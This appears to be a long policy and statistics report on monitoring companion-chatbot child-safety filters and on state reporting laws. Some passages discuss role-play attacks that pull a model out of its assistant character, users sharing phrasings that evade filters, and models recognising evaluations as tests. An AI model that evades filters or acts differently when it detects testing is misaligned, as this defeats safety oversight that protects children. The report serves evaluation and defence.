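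CompanionGuard's published scores imply that it caught about 74% of the unsafe replies in the test and wrongly flagged about 27% of the safe ones. The model it was built from caught about 16% and wrongly flagged 3% under the same policy. CompanionGuard should raise fewer false alarms in ordinary use, because the safe examples in the test came from conversations that were about to fail. Even so, it looks better suited to choosing conversations for a second check than to blocking replies by itself.

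Rechecking the whole conversation at every turn also takes a lot of computation. If all turns are the same length, a 100-turn conversation requires processing 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 turns of text. Checking only every tenth turn reduces that to 550, but a harmful reply could then go unnoticed for nine turns. A sensible compromise is to check each reply with a little recent context and run the full check every few turns, or sooner if a warning sign appears.

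Another method, suggested by Liu and colleagues' results, is to collect only the child's messages in a fresh prompt and ask a model to assess them together. This could keep the chatbot's earlier concessions from influencing the assessment. It would miss manipulation by the chatbot, so it can't replace a check that reads both sides.

### Repeating instructions and steadying the model

Repeating the operator's instructions about minors every few turns is easy and would directly address the second cause. It may not be enough if the instructions themselves are weak. For example, SAFE-Teen's prompt for teenagers did not improve responses to indirect signs of suicide risk, and repeating it would probably not help.

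Developers can also intervene inside the model. Lu and colleagues set a lower limit on how far its internal state could move from the assistant character. If **h** is the state, **v** the direction towards that character and *τ* the limit, the new state is

**h**′ = **h** − min(**h** · **v** − *τ*, 0) **v**

The method changes the model's internal state only when it falls below a set limit. This cut harmful replies to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on the study's ability tests. The method needs access to the model's internal workings, so an operator that rents a model from another company usually can't use it. It might also spoil harmless fiction, which often requires a chatbot to stay in character.

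### Session limits

Microsoft temporarily capped the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot in 2023, after finding that longer ones were more likely to stray from the intended tone. Whether a cap reduces failures depends on how the risk per turn changes during a conversation. If the risk is a constant 0.5% per turn, the chance of at least one failure in 100 turns is about 39%, whether they occur in one conversation or are split across ten. If the risk instead starts at 0.01% and grows by 0.01 percentage points each turn, that chance is about 40% for one conversation of 100 turns but only about 5% for ten new conversations of 10 turns each.

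California's default limit of one hour per session, which also serves to reduce overuse, still allows long conversations. At one exchange a minute, a child could receive 60 replies, more than in Salmani and Lewis' longest conversations. A break doesn't remove the earlier text, so if the child returns to the same chat, the model may process all of it again. To address the weakening of safeguards, the operator would need to limit the number of turns or start a new conversation.

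Morrin and colleagues cite research on psychotherapy and crisis lines that links abrupt endings to worse outcomes. This research concerns human helpers, but it adds to the case for letting a chatbot finish a crisis response before any limit applies.

### California's memory clause

SB 1119 is meant to keep safeguards from weakening across conversations. From July 2027, operators must turn off "persistent conversational memory" by default, which the act's text on CalMatters defines as a chatbot's use of prior conversations in future ones. As with the act's time limits, only a parent can change this setting.

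The terms are looser for users aged 16 and 17. An operator can store their old chats so they can continue them, as long as it doesn't use those chats to build a lasting profile. It can also turn memory on by default if it has "effective guardrails against the risk of degradation" of its child safety measures. The guardrails can be controls that stop memory from recalling, reinforcing or extending earlier conversations on high-risk topics, or "research-backed technical controls", including limits on multi-turn conversations.

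The exception for stored chats covers only older teenagers, so reopening yesterday's chat may count as persistent memory for a 13-year-old. If so, she would have to start a new chat unless a parent had changed the setting. This would protect her from a conversation that had gone wrong, but the chatbot could also lose the information that she had talked about suicide the day before. To address this, the act excludes information needed for a child's safety from its definition of memory, which seems to allow notes like OpenAI's safety summaries. Such notes need to be accurate, because a mistaken one could make a chatbot treat a child as suicidal when she isn't. In OpenAI's own tests, its summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

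The act doesn't define "degradation" or say how effective the guardrails must be. An operator could test them by running the same conversations with memory on and off and comparing the risk at each turn. The guardrail requirement covers only memory that is on by default for older teenagers, so a parent could turn memory on for a 12-year-old without triggering it. The operator would still have to take reasonable measures against the act's fourteen prohibited outputs and mitigate any risks its own assessment had identified.

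## Detecting decline over months and model updates

A chatbot may handle the same conversation well in March and badly in June. An operator that tests its safeguards only before launch will miss the decline, as will a parent who tries the product once.

### What changes

| What changes | How it can weaken protection | Would rerunning an old test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A new version is more willing to play romantic roles | Yes, if the test covers that behaviour |
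| The classifier | Retraining on one kind of harm makes it worse at another | Yes |
| The policy or instructions | A reworded exception lets too much through | Yes, unless the operator also changes the test's answers |
| Users' language and topics | Children adopt a new word for self-harm | No |
| Attempts to evade the filter | Users share a phrasing that gets past it | No |
| The outside world | A helpline closes | Only if graders check the number |

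The problem in the last row has already come up. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that its newest model might still recommend an eating-disorder helpline that no longer exists. Instructions in the company's own app correct this, but other companies that build on the model have to add the correction themselves.

Some of these changes happen between model updates. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often ChatGPT misbehaved between August 2025 and March 2026. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during the life of one version than from one version to the next. OpenAI, where the researchers work, was also adjusting the chatbot's instructions during that time, so they can't say how much of the variation came from users. Whatever the cause, an operator that tests only at updates will miss some of this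 variation.

### Documented changes between versions

In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 without changing its name. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 51% to 98% for emotional reliance and from 27% to 93% for mental health, a category that covers signs of delusion, psychosis and mania.

Some of that improvement was lost within weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares the October version with its successor, GPT-5.1 Instant. Acceptable replies fell from 98.6% to 94.5% for emotional reliance, from 94.4% to 88.3% for mental health and from 95.1% to 91.7% for sexual content. Unacceptable replies for emotional reliance therefore became about four times as common, rising from 1.4% to 5.5%. Scores for self-harm improved slightly. Early measurements on live traffic also suggested a decline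 for emotional reliance, but a slight improvement for mental health, both with low statistical confidence.

A month later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 had improved on mental health and emotional reliance. However, GPT-5.2 Instant refused fewer requests for sexualised text. OpenAI said this did not materially affect users it knew to be minors, and it added safeguards for everyone else. OpenAI had barely begun predicting users' ages at the time, so a 15-year-old whom ChatGPT took for an adult depended on those safeguards.

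Anthropic's June 2026 results show how a test of single messages can miss a decline. The score for single messages about suicide and self-harm stayed above 99% from Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Mythos 5. In longer conversations, the share that Anthropic judged appropriate throughout fell from 70% (±13 points) to 54% (±14). If those are the usual 95% margins, the second score rests on only about 50 conversations, and the margin for the difference is

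√(13² + 14²) ≈ 19 points

The 16-point fall could therefore be due to chance. But the experts who read the conversations also thought the new model handled them slightly worse. It more often suggested substitutes for self-harm that clinicians dispute, and it put diagnostic labels on users' distress. The fall and the experts' judgment together make a real decline likely, though its size is uncertain.

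The public version, Claude Fable 5, scored 58% without instructions and 96% with those from Anthropic's app. Anthropic doesn't allow minors to use that app, but it lets other companies build products for minors on its models. A company that switched models without adding similar instructions could have weakened its safeguards.

Other updates have brought improvement or little change. Anthropic reported a rise from 97.2% to 98.6% on single messages about suicide and self-harm between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, and later found Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 on child safety and wellbeing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports better scores than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories for under-18s. The smaller GPT-6 Luna did worse than its predecessor on self-harm, a difference the card calls "not statistically significant". A small test can miss a large decline, so readers need the number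 of test cases to judge whether that result is reassuring.

The same caution applies to tests by critics. Futurism reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate got harmful content in 63 of 120 replies from GPT-5 and 52 of 120 from GPT-4o, and called the newer model more dangerous. If the replies were independent, two equally safe models would show a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. OpenAI responded that the test came before its October update.

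### When the measurement changes

Scores can also move because the company has changed the test. OpenAI's October and November documents both score the August and October versions of GPT-5:

| | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance, October document | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Emotional reliance, November document | 68.8% | 98.6% |
| Suicidal or self-harm intent, October document | 87.4% | 93.3% |
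| Suicidal or self-harm intent, November document | 89.3% | 89.3% |

The October document shows a six-point improvement in replies to users with suicidal or self-harm intent, and the November document shows none. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns readers not to compare scores across documents, because the company's policies, graders and test data change. An operator has to run the old and new versions at the same time, with the same grader, to find out whether an update made replies worse.

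### Why the overall block rate is a poor alarm

The number an operator can watch most cheaply is the share of all messages that its filter blocks. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

block rate = *b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

Take the low-threshold filter from the earlier example (95% recall, a 1% false-positive rate and a 0.1% base rate), and let prohibited messages double while recall halves:

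| Per million messages | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited messages | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Prohibited messages blocked | 950 | 950 |
| Acceptable messages blocked | 9,990 | 9,980 |
| Block rate | 1.094% | 1.093% |
| Prohibited messages missed | 50 | 1,050 |

The filter misses 21 times as many prohibited messages, but the block rate has hardly changed. Even if the filter caught no prohibited messages and nothing else changed, the block rate would only fall to 0.999%. A rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.1% would hide that drop.

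### Fixed tests and fresh ones

A better way to detect decline is for the operator to rerun a private set of test conversations with agreed answers at every update. The set should include long conversations, and also harmless ones that resemble dangerous ones, since an update can make a filter block too much. The operator should test the whole product, including its filters. OpenAI runs its published tests on hard prompts without its system-level safeguards, which is a fair way to judge a model but would not reveal that a filter had stopped working.

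Using the same cases twice makes small changes easier to detect, because the operator can ignore every case with the same result both times. If *x* is the number of cases that only the old version caught and *y* the number that only the new one caught, the test statistic is

*z* = (*x* − *y*) / √(*x* + *y*)

and a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose the old version catches 413 of 435 prohibited cases and the new one 391, with *x* = 30 and *y* = 8. Then *z* is 3.6. If the two versions had faced separate sets of 435 cases and got the same totals, *z* would be only 2.8.

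A fixed set of test cases won't show whether children have started using words it doesn't contain. That requires fresh cases, but a lower score on fresh cases may only mean that they are harder. Running the old version on them too helps the operator tell whether the update caused the drop. If both versions do worse on the fresh cases than on the fixed ones, the language has probably changed or the new cases are harder. If the new version does worse than the old one on the same cases, the update caused the difference. An operator that rents its model from another company can make this comparison only while the old version remains available.

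### How test sets go stale or leak into training

A test becomes less useful once every recent model passes it. By the time OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent, its models scored almost perfectly on its standard test for prohibited content, and the company said the test could no longer reliably detect small changes. OpenAI then built harder tests from conversations that its existing models had handled badly.

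A test built from the old model's failures is biased in favor of the new model. The old model starts with a low score, so a new model that is no safer overall but fails on different cases will look like an improvement. Similarly, OpenAI said it expected earlier models to score low on one of its jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra because the prompts were designed to defeat them. An operator can reduce the bias by adding cases the old model handled well and some drawn at random.

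Test cases can also leak into training. A developer might fix a failure by training on the cases that revealed it, or collect a published test while gathering web data. The model may then learn the answers to those cases without learning to handle new ones. Two tests in the GPT-5.2 document came from data that OpenAI had used for training. These tests concern instructions hidden in emails and other outside data, not child safety. OpenAI acknowledged that they could not show how the model would handle new attacks.

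To guard against leaks, an operator can keep the test set away from the people who train the model and never train directly on the prompts the model fails. It can also measure the problem, as OpenAI did in GPT-6 Astra's jailbreak tests by taking half the prompts from an attacking model that had not supplied any training data. A large gap in results between the two halves would suggest that the model had learned particular attacks.

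### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues tested a method that uses recent conversations instead of written test cases. It takes a random sample of them, removes the chatbot's last reply from each, and has the new version write a replacement. Another model then grades the replacements to estimate, before release, how often the new version would misbehave in ordinary use.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of ChatGPT and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. In the 13 comparisons where the true rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 12 times. OpenAI's hard-prompt tests did so 7 times, about as often as a tester might have by guessing. Replay did less well at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, and one of its forecasts was too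 low by a factor of 21.

Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. A detector classified at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of both real and replayed conversations. The traditional tests were mostly coding, mathematics and staged misconduct, so a realistic conversation with a simulated teenager might be harder to recognise as a test.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used replay to forecast that prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad replies on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. Either result could be due to chance, because OpenAI used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories it checked. At that level, ten categories that had not changed would produce one false signal on average. Detecting a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% with 80% power at the usual 5% level requires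 about 235,000 graded replies from each version.

The method replaces only one reply, so it can't show whether a child becomes more dependent over several weeks of conversations with the new version. Outsiders can try the method on public collections of chats. Using one such collection, gathered in 2023 and 2024, Williams and colleagues were right 64% of the time when predicting which of two models would do better.

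### Labelling live traffic

People can estimate recall directly by reading a random sample of messages and checking which prohibited ones the filter caught. The difficulty is finding enough prohibited messages. Suppose an operator wants to detect a fall in recall from *p*₁ = 95% to *p*₂ = 90%, with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it happens) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If *p̄* is the average of the two, each period needs

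*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p̄* = 92.5%, this becomes

*n* = [1.96 × 0.3725 + 0.842 × 0.3708]² / 0.0025 ≈ 435

The operator would need 435 truly prohibited messages from each of the two periods being compared. If 0.1% of messages are prohibited, a random sample would need about 435,000 messages to contain that many. At one minute per message, each sample would take 7,250 hours to label.

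*Stratified sampling* reduces the labelling work by dividing messages into groups by score and labelling more from the groups where prohibited messages are likely. In the earlier example of a million messages, before recall fell, the filter blocks 10,940 messages, of which 950 are prohibited, and it misses another 50 prohibited messages. Suppose 40 of those 50 are among the 20,000 messages that scored just below the threshold. Labelling a random 5,000 of that group would find about ten prohibited messages, which gives an estimate of 40 for the whole group.

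The other 969,060 messages have very low scores and contain only ten prohibited ones. A reviewer who labelled 5,000 of them would probably find none. By the rule of three, that only rules out a rate above 3/5,000, or about 580 prohibited messages in the group, so recall could be from about 60% to 96%. Stratified sampling therefore works well for near misses but poorly for a new slang word that the classifier scores close to zero.

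The operator can fill this gap with *planted tests*, which are prohibited messages that staff write and send from test accounts registered to teenagers. Because staff already know the right answer for each message, 435 planted tests provide as much statistical power as the random sample of 435,000. But they measure recall only for the kinds of message staff thought of, so staff should base new tests on the misses that labelling and user reports find.

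### Checks that need fewer labels

An operator can compare the distribution of classifier scores from month to month without labelling anything. One common measure is the population stability index. If *e* is the share of messages in a score band in the earlier month and *a* the share in the later one, then

PSI = sum over all bands of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*)

Analysts often start to investigate when the index reaches 0.1. The index is good at revealing a sudden change in what users write about, or a faulty classifier that gives everything a similar score, but it is almost useless for rare harms. If the filter in the example no longer caught any prohibited messages, and the only bands were "blocked" and "allowed", the index would be about 0.00009. Comparing the old and new classifiers' scores on the same messages is more useful, because reviewers can then read only the messages whose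 scores changed most.

A second classifier, built in a different way, can provide a rough estimate of the first one's recall. If reviewers confirm that 800 of the messages the second classifier flagged are prohibited, and the first classifier had blocked 760 of those, the first classifier's estimated recall is 760/800, or 95%. A fall in this figure from month to month may mean that the first classifier is missing more prohibited messages.

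The estimate assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. If children start sending another 100 prohibited messages in slang that neither classifier detects, the first classifier's true recall falls to 950/1,100, or 86%, but the estimate stays at 95%. Two classifiers trained on the same set of old examples are especially likely to miss the same messages.

User reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, such as a chatbot giving out a disconnected helpline number. But they arrive late, and the number of reports depends on how willing people are to complain. A news story about chatbots may double the number in a week even though the product hasn't changed.

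### Control charts and cumulative sums

An operator that runs planted tests every week needs a rule for deciding when a bad result is more than chance. A *control chart* plots each week's result and raises an alarm when one falls outside a set limit. Suppose staff write 100 new planted tests a week and the filter normally misses 5% of them. An alarm set at 12 or more misses would go off by chance about once every 230 weeks.

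A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, adds up evidence from several weeks, so it responds sooner to a small decline that persists. If *x* is the number of misses this week, the operator updates a running total *S* with

new *S* = max(0, old *S* + *x* − 7)

and raises an alarm when *S* reaches 6. The 7 lies between the 5 misses expected normally and the 10 expected if recall fell to 90%. In normal weeks *S* stays near zero, but after a decline it tends to climb. The table compares the two rules, assuming that the tests are independent.

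| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay if recall falls to 90% | Average delay if recall falls to 92.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or more misses in one week | About 230 weeks | 3.4 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Cumulative sum reaches 6 | About 225 weeks | 2.6 weeks | 8 weeks |

The cumulative sum is faster in both cases for almost the same number of false alarms. Raising its limit would reduce false alarms but lengthen the delay. If the operator ran a separate chart for each of the fourteen outputs in California's law, one of them would give a false alarm about every 16 weeks. That seems tolerable if an alarm only prompts a larger test, but it would be too frequent if each one led the operator to withdraw an update.

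### Privacy limits on labelling minors' chats

Nearly all of the 435,000 messages in a random sample would be innocent, and many would come from private conversations that children never expected an adult to read. This is a strong reason to use planted tests first and have people read real chats only when no other method works.

Rules on children's data also limit what operators can collect. Under the August 2026 draft of Colorado's rules, the default settings on a minor's account would prevent the chatbot from retaining information from earlier sessions or using the minor's data for training. The Colorado Department of Law included an exception for data kept for the minimum time needed to meet a safety obligation, such as safeguarding a minor. This appears to allow operators to keep a sample briefly to check the filter, but it is less clear that they could then train a better classifier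 on the mistakes they found.

Consent can also bias the results. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded temporary chats. If minors' accounts are excluded by default, a replay study built this way will contain few conversations from recognised minors, all from accounts where the child or a parent changed the setting. It will also include minors whom the operator has mistaken for adults. An estimate for all users could then stay level while the safeguards for teenagers got worse.

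Operators can intrude less on minors' privacy by having a model grade conversations automatically and keeping only the counts for each age group. People would still need to check some of the grades, because the grader's accuracy can decline too. In the GPT-5.2 tests, OpenAI traced some apparent safety failures to mistakes by its grader. For a small sample of conversations, the operator could ask teenagers and their parents for permission, remove names and places, and delete the text once two reviewers have labelled it. Children hiding something from their parents are unlikely to be in that sample, so staff would have to cover their situations with planted tests.

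## What operators must report and auditors can check

An operator that runs planted tests every week may know within a month that its filter has got worse. Outsiders will find out only if the operator must report a figure to them that changes when the filter fails. Australia's regulator can require companies it selects to answer questions. California and Colorado will collect figures from operators every year, and California will also require independent audits.

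### California's count of crisis referrals

From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their protocols for detecting suicidal thoughts and preventing harmful replies about suicide. The office will post the data on its website. SB 1119 removes SB 243's duties towards known minors but keeps the reporting requirement.

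A count of referrals is hard to interpret on its own. An operator might report 50,000 referrals because many of its users are in distress, because its classifier flags remarks like "this homework is killing me", or because it has a lot of users. The count also combines adults and minors. SB 243 limits the report to the items it lists, so an operator doesn't have to disclose how many conversations it handled or how many people it failed to refer.

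### What Colorado's draft adds

Colorado's chatbot law, HB 26-1263, requires a similar report. It also lets the attorney general demand "any additional metrics necessary to determine the efficacy and reliability" of safeguards, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The Colorado Department of Law used this power in Rule 13 of its August 2026 draft, under which an operator would report:

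- the total number of conversations in the same period as the referrals
- the share of referrals that went to users who really showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm risk
- the measures it uses to judge whether its suicide and self-harm protocols work, and "their values over time"
- how many users it first took for adults and later found to be minors, and the reverse
- how often someone reported that a minor had received sexual content, how many of those reports were true, and how many other cases the operator found itself
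- the average and median time it took to resolve those reports

The department held a hearing on its revised draft on 26 October but had not published a final version by early December. Crenshaw expected the final rules to be published only shortly before they take effect on 1 January 2027.

Dividing the referral count by the total number of conversations gives a rate that a regulator can compare from year to year. The second figure, which the draft calls "referral accuracy", is precision. It doesn't measure missed cases, because a user whom the filter missed received no referral and so isn't counted.

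Operators would have to judge referral accuracy by an "evidence-based method", such as the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale or the question about self-harm in a common depression questionnaire. Clinicians normally use these tools by asking a person questions. An operator has only a transcript, so it would need either reviewers to infer the answers or a chatbot that asked the questions. Two operators that chose different approaches could not meaningfully compare their results.

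The measures of reliability may be the most useful part of the report. An operator would have to explain how it finds and measures cases its protocols missed, and how it checks that the protocols still work over time and after changes to the service. But the draft does not say which measures to use. Tracking recall every month would reveal a decline, while relying on user complaints might not.

The time taken to resolve reports doesn't show whether the operator fixed anything, because the draft counts a report as resolved once the operator has finished reviewing it. The figure on age errors can also mislead, since an operator that never rechecks its users' ages would find no errors to report.

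The draft requires only a general description of the operator's methods for handling simulated emotional dependence, including how they address risks that build up through continuous use. This may be sensible while nobody agrees on how to count such cases, but it gives the regulator no figure to track.

The draft's first deadline also needs correcting, because operators would have to submit a report "covering calendar year 2027" by 1 July 2027, when half of that year would remain. Later reports would cover the previous calendar year. The department could ask for records or a demonstration to verify any part of a report, and the operator would have 30 days to comply.

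### Retesting after updates

Colorado's draft also gives operators a reason to test their safeguards between reports. Under Rule 11.3, the department would consider whether an operator had periodically used realistic scenarios involving minors to test its measures against sexual content, checked that the measures still worked after model updates or new features, and promptly fixed any weaknesses. Rule 11.4 has similar factors for simulated dependence, but also calls for checks after changes to the safety systems themselves, which would include a retrained classifier or a new threshold.

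These are factors for judging compliance, so an operator that skipped a retest would not automatically break the law. But it would be in a weak position if a fault that the test would have found later harmed a child. Rule 11.3 also gives weight to documents showing that the operator evaluated a measure, found its limits and considered alternatives. One alternative the draft names is not offering the chatbot at all.

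### Risk assessments and incident reports in California

From July 2027, SB 1119 requires an operator to complete a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot that children can use. According to the act's text on CalMatters, a substantial modification is any update that "materially changes its functionality or performance". The assessment must summarise the test results for each kind of harm the act covers, including physical harm and severe psychological harm, and the operator must take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds.

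The operator must cite the public benchmarks it consulted and, if it used no other tests, justify that choice. The act doesn't name a benchmark or set a passing score, and the same chatbot can look very different on different published tests, so an operator has some freedom to choose one that suits it.

The operator must reassess only after changing something, so a fall in recall caused by children's new slang would not trigger a reassessment. The operator also decides, at least at first, whether an update is material. A small threshold change may look minor to an engineer but let through many more harmful replies.

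Operators must also give the public a way to report child-safety incidents to them, and by 2028 the attorney general must set up a separate channel for complaints. The act doesn't require operators to publish the number of incidents or forward the reports to the state. Unless a regulator investigates, it will therefore see only the complaints people send it.

An operator must keep the relevant records for at least three years if it has alerted a parent to a credible and imminent threat, or if it knows that a child died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot. These records could become important evidence in court. But if the filter misses a crisis, there may be no alert, and the operator may delete the conversation before it learns what happened.

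### Audits from 2029

Operators covered by SB 1119's audit rules must have an independent child-safety audit by 1 January 2029, or before launch if the chatbot comes out later, and another every two years. After the first audit, they must also have one before releasing any substantial modification that their own assessment shows is riskier for children.

The auditor must describe the operator's policies, its protections and the operator's tests of whether those protections worked. The act guarantees access to the documents the auditor reasonably needs, though the operator can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The act does not expressly guarantee access to children's conversations or require the auditor to test the chatbot. An auditor can therefore establish when an operator measured recall and what the result was, but may have to take the quality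 of the test cases largely on trust.

The state will receive less of this information than legislators once planned. An earlier version of the bill required auditors to send their reports to the attorney general, who would have published an annual report on them from 2028. Under the final act, the operator sends the attorney general its own summary within 30 business days and posts a shorter one online within 90 days. The attorney general can obtain the full report only "for cause," which a bland summary may never provide, and must keep it confidential.

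SB 1119 contains two versions of the audit section. One applies if AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors, takes effect by 1 January 2027, and the other applies if it doesn't. The deadlines, access rights and summaries are the same in both. The version that applies without AB 1405 also requires auditors to be independent, forbids operators from tying auditors' pay to the result, and requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. The other version omits these rules, presumably because AB 1405 has its own.

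Until 2032, operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year are exempt from audits, but not from risk assessments. The exemption spares small companies a large expense, but it probably covers most specialised companion apps. Two of the four companion apps that eSafety questioned in Australia had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation, which suggests that some exempt services will need an audit more than the companies required to have one.

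### Following one failure through the reports

Suppose the recall of a classifier that triggers crisis referrals falls from 95% to 76% at the start of March 2028. The table shows two ways this could happen, assuming that one conversation in 1,000 contains real signs of risk. In the first, an update makes the classifier miss more cases. In the second, the operator raises the threshold to reduce false alarms.

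| Per million conversations | Before March | After a faulty update | After a higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct referrals | 950 | 760 | 760 |
| Mistaken referrals | 999 | 999 | 200 |
| All referrals | 1,949 | 1,759 | 960 |
| Referral accuracy | 49% | 43% | 79% |
| Missed cases | 50 | 240 | 240 |

The filter misses almost five times as many people in both cases. Referral accuracy rises sharply with the higher threshold, so a regulator who relied on that figure would judge the operator favorably.

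The faulty update is hard to detect for a different reason. An annual report would average two good months with ten bad ones, giving 1,791 referrals per million conversations and an accuracy of 44%. A regulator might notice the change but could not tell whether the filter had got worse or fewer users were in distress. If the number of conversations with real signs of risk had risen by 20% that year, both figures would be the same as before the fault, even though the filter would have missed 250 cases per million.

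| Source of information | Would it reveal the fall? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 referral count | Not reliably, since growth in users could hide it | July 2029 |
| Colorado referral rate and accuracy | Not reliably, and accuracy may improve | July 2029 |
| Colorado reliability measures | Yes, if the operator tracks recall and reports it by month | July 2029 |
| SB 1119 risk assessment | Yes, if an update caused the fall and the operator tested for it | Before release, but only to the operator |
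| Complaints | Probably not, because few users know that they should have received a referral | At any time |
| SB 1119 audit | Possibly, if the operator's test records show it | By January 2029, or around 2030 if the first audit came before March 2028 |

Colorado's report could show the fall clearly, but not until 16 months after it happened. The department could request the underlying records sooner only if it already had a report to verify. Only California's risk assessment could stop a faulty update before it reached children, but that depends on the operator testing the right thing.

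Colorado's figures would reveal the fault more clearly if it were in the filter for sexual content. When the filter's recall falls from 95% to 76%, the share of prohibited replies that reach minors rises from 5% to 24%. If people complained at the same rate, true reports would also rise almost fivefold, which is much easier to notice than a one-fifth drop in blocked replies. The draft requires no equivalent count of replies that encouraged a minor to self-harm. Adding one would give the regulator a better warning than referral accuracy does, although still only once a year.

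### Figures that reward the wrong behaviour

An operator could improve its reported figures without making its chatbot safer. It could raise referral accuracy by referring only users who state their intentions outright and leaving out teenagers who only hint at them. It could increase the number of referrals by showing a helpline after every sad message, or shorten resolution times by dismissing reports quickly. This doesn't require dishonesty, and a manager who sets a target for one of these numbers may cause it by accident.

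Reporting recall alongside precision would make the first tactic visible. An operator could report monthly recall on planted tests with little effort, but it could also write easy tests. To guard against this, a regulator or auditor could supply some of the cases and keep them secret until the test.

### Disputes over cost and secrecy

Business groups have objected mainly to the timetable and the workload. At the October hearing, technology, banking and other industry groups complained of possible conflicts with existing laws and too little time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The law firm Seyfarth also raised the workload in its August update, *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026), whose title continues "These Create More Operational Work than the Statutes Suggest".

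The US Chamber of Commerce wants a grace period, staged deadlines, or at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Crenshaw also objects that the department has not estimated what compliance would cost. Colorado law gave anyone five days after the draft's publication to request a cost-benefit analysis, which is very little time for a small company to notice the draft and respond.

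The complaint about time is fair for the figures. An operator has to start logging conversations in January to report on them later, and it can't log the right things until it has the final definitions. The complaint is less convincing as a reason to delay the safeguards, since legislators passed the law in May.

The Colorado Department of Law's statement of purpose, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules*, calls for a report that is not "overly burdensome and duplicative". The draft would let an operator submit a similar report from another state, with an appendix for anything missing. A company that already counts referrals for California would not have to write a new report from scratch.

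Some in industry and elsewhere want more detailed rules. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the department in its *Pre-Rulemaking Informal Input* (2026) to specify what evidence operators should keep and to give objective indicators of emotional dependence. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2026) asked for specific rules on creating and running crisis protocols. The August draft partly meets these requests by listing testing factors and protocol details, but these also add to the work that businesses complain about.

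The Chamber's arguments about trade secrets concern automated decisions, such as those on credit. It fears that people could use a disclosed score to work out how a model operates. A chatbot operator could raise the same objection to Rule 13, which suggests that operators describe the "criteria or thresholds" for escalating a case, but the reports would contain only aggregate figures, and the law's protection for trade secrets would apply to them.

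The consumer groups EPIC, CFA and Fairplay reject the argument that disclosures are too burdensome. In *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations* (2026), they expected businesses to make this argument and replied that the law exists to protect consumers and that legislators had already weakened it to help businesses. That passage is also about automated decisions, so it answers the Chamber's general complaint but doesn't show that any particular chatbot figure is worth the burden of reporting it. The groups pressed again for stronger rules at the October hearing, where a lawyer from EPIC, a privacy organisation, testified.

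Parents who campaign with the group Blue Rising want legislators to strengthen the statute in 2027 because they consider a standard of "reasonable" and "technically feasible" measures too weak (Wilson, 2026, *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*). Attorney General Phil Weiser appeared beside them in October while running for governor. Crenshaw points out that the attorney general's promise to focus on the worst violations at first does not bind later enforcement decisions, most of which Weiser's successor will make.
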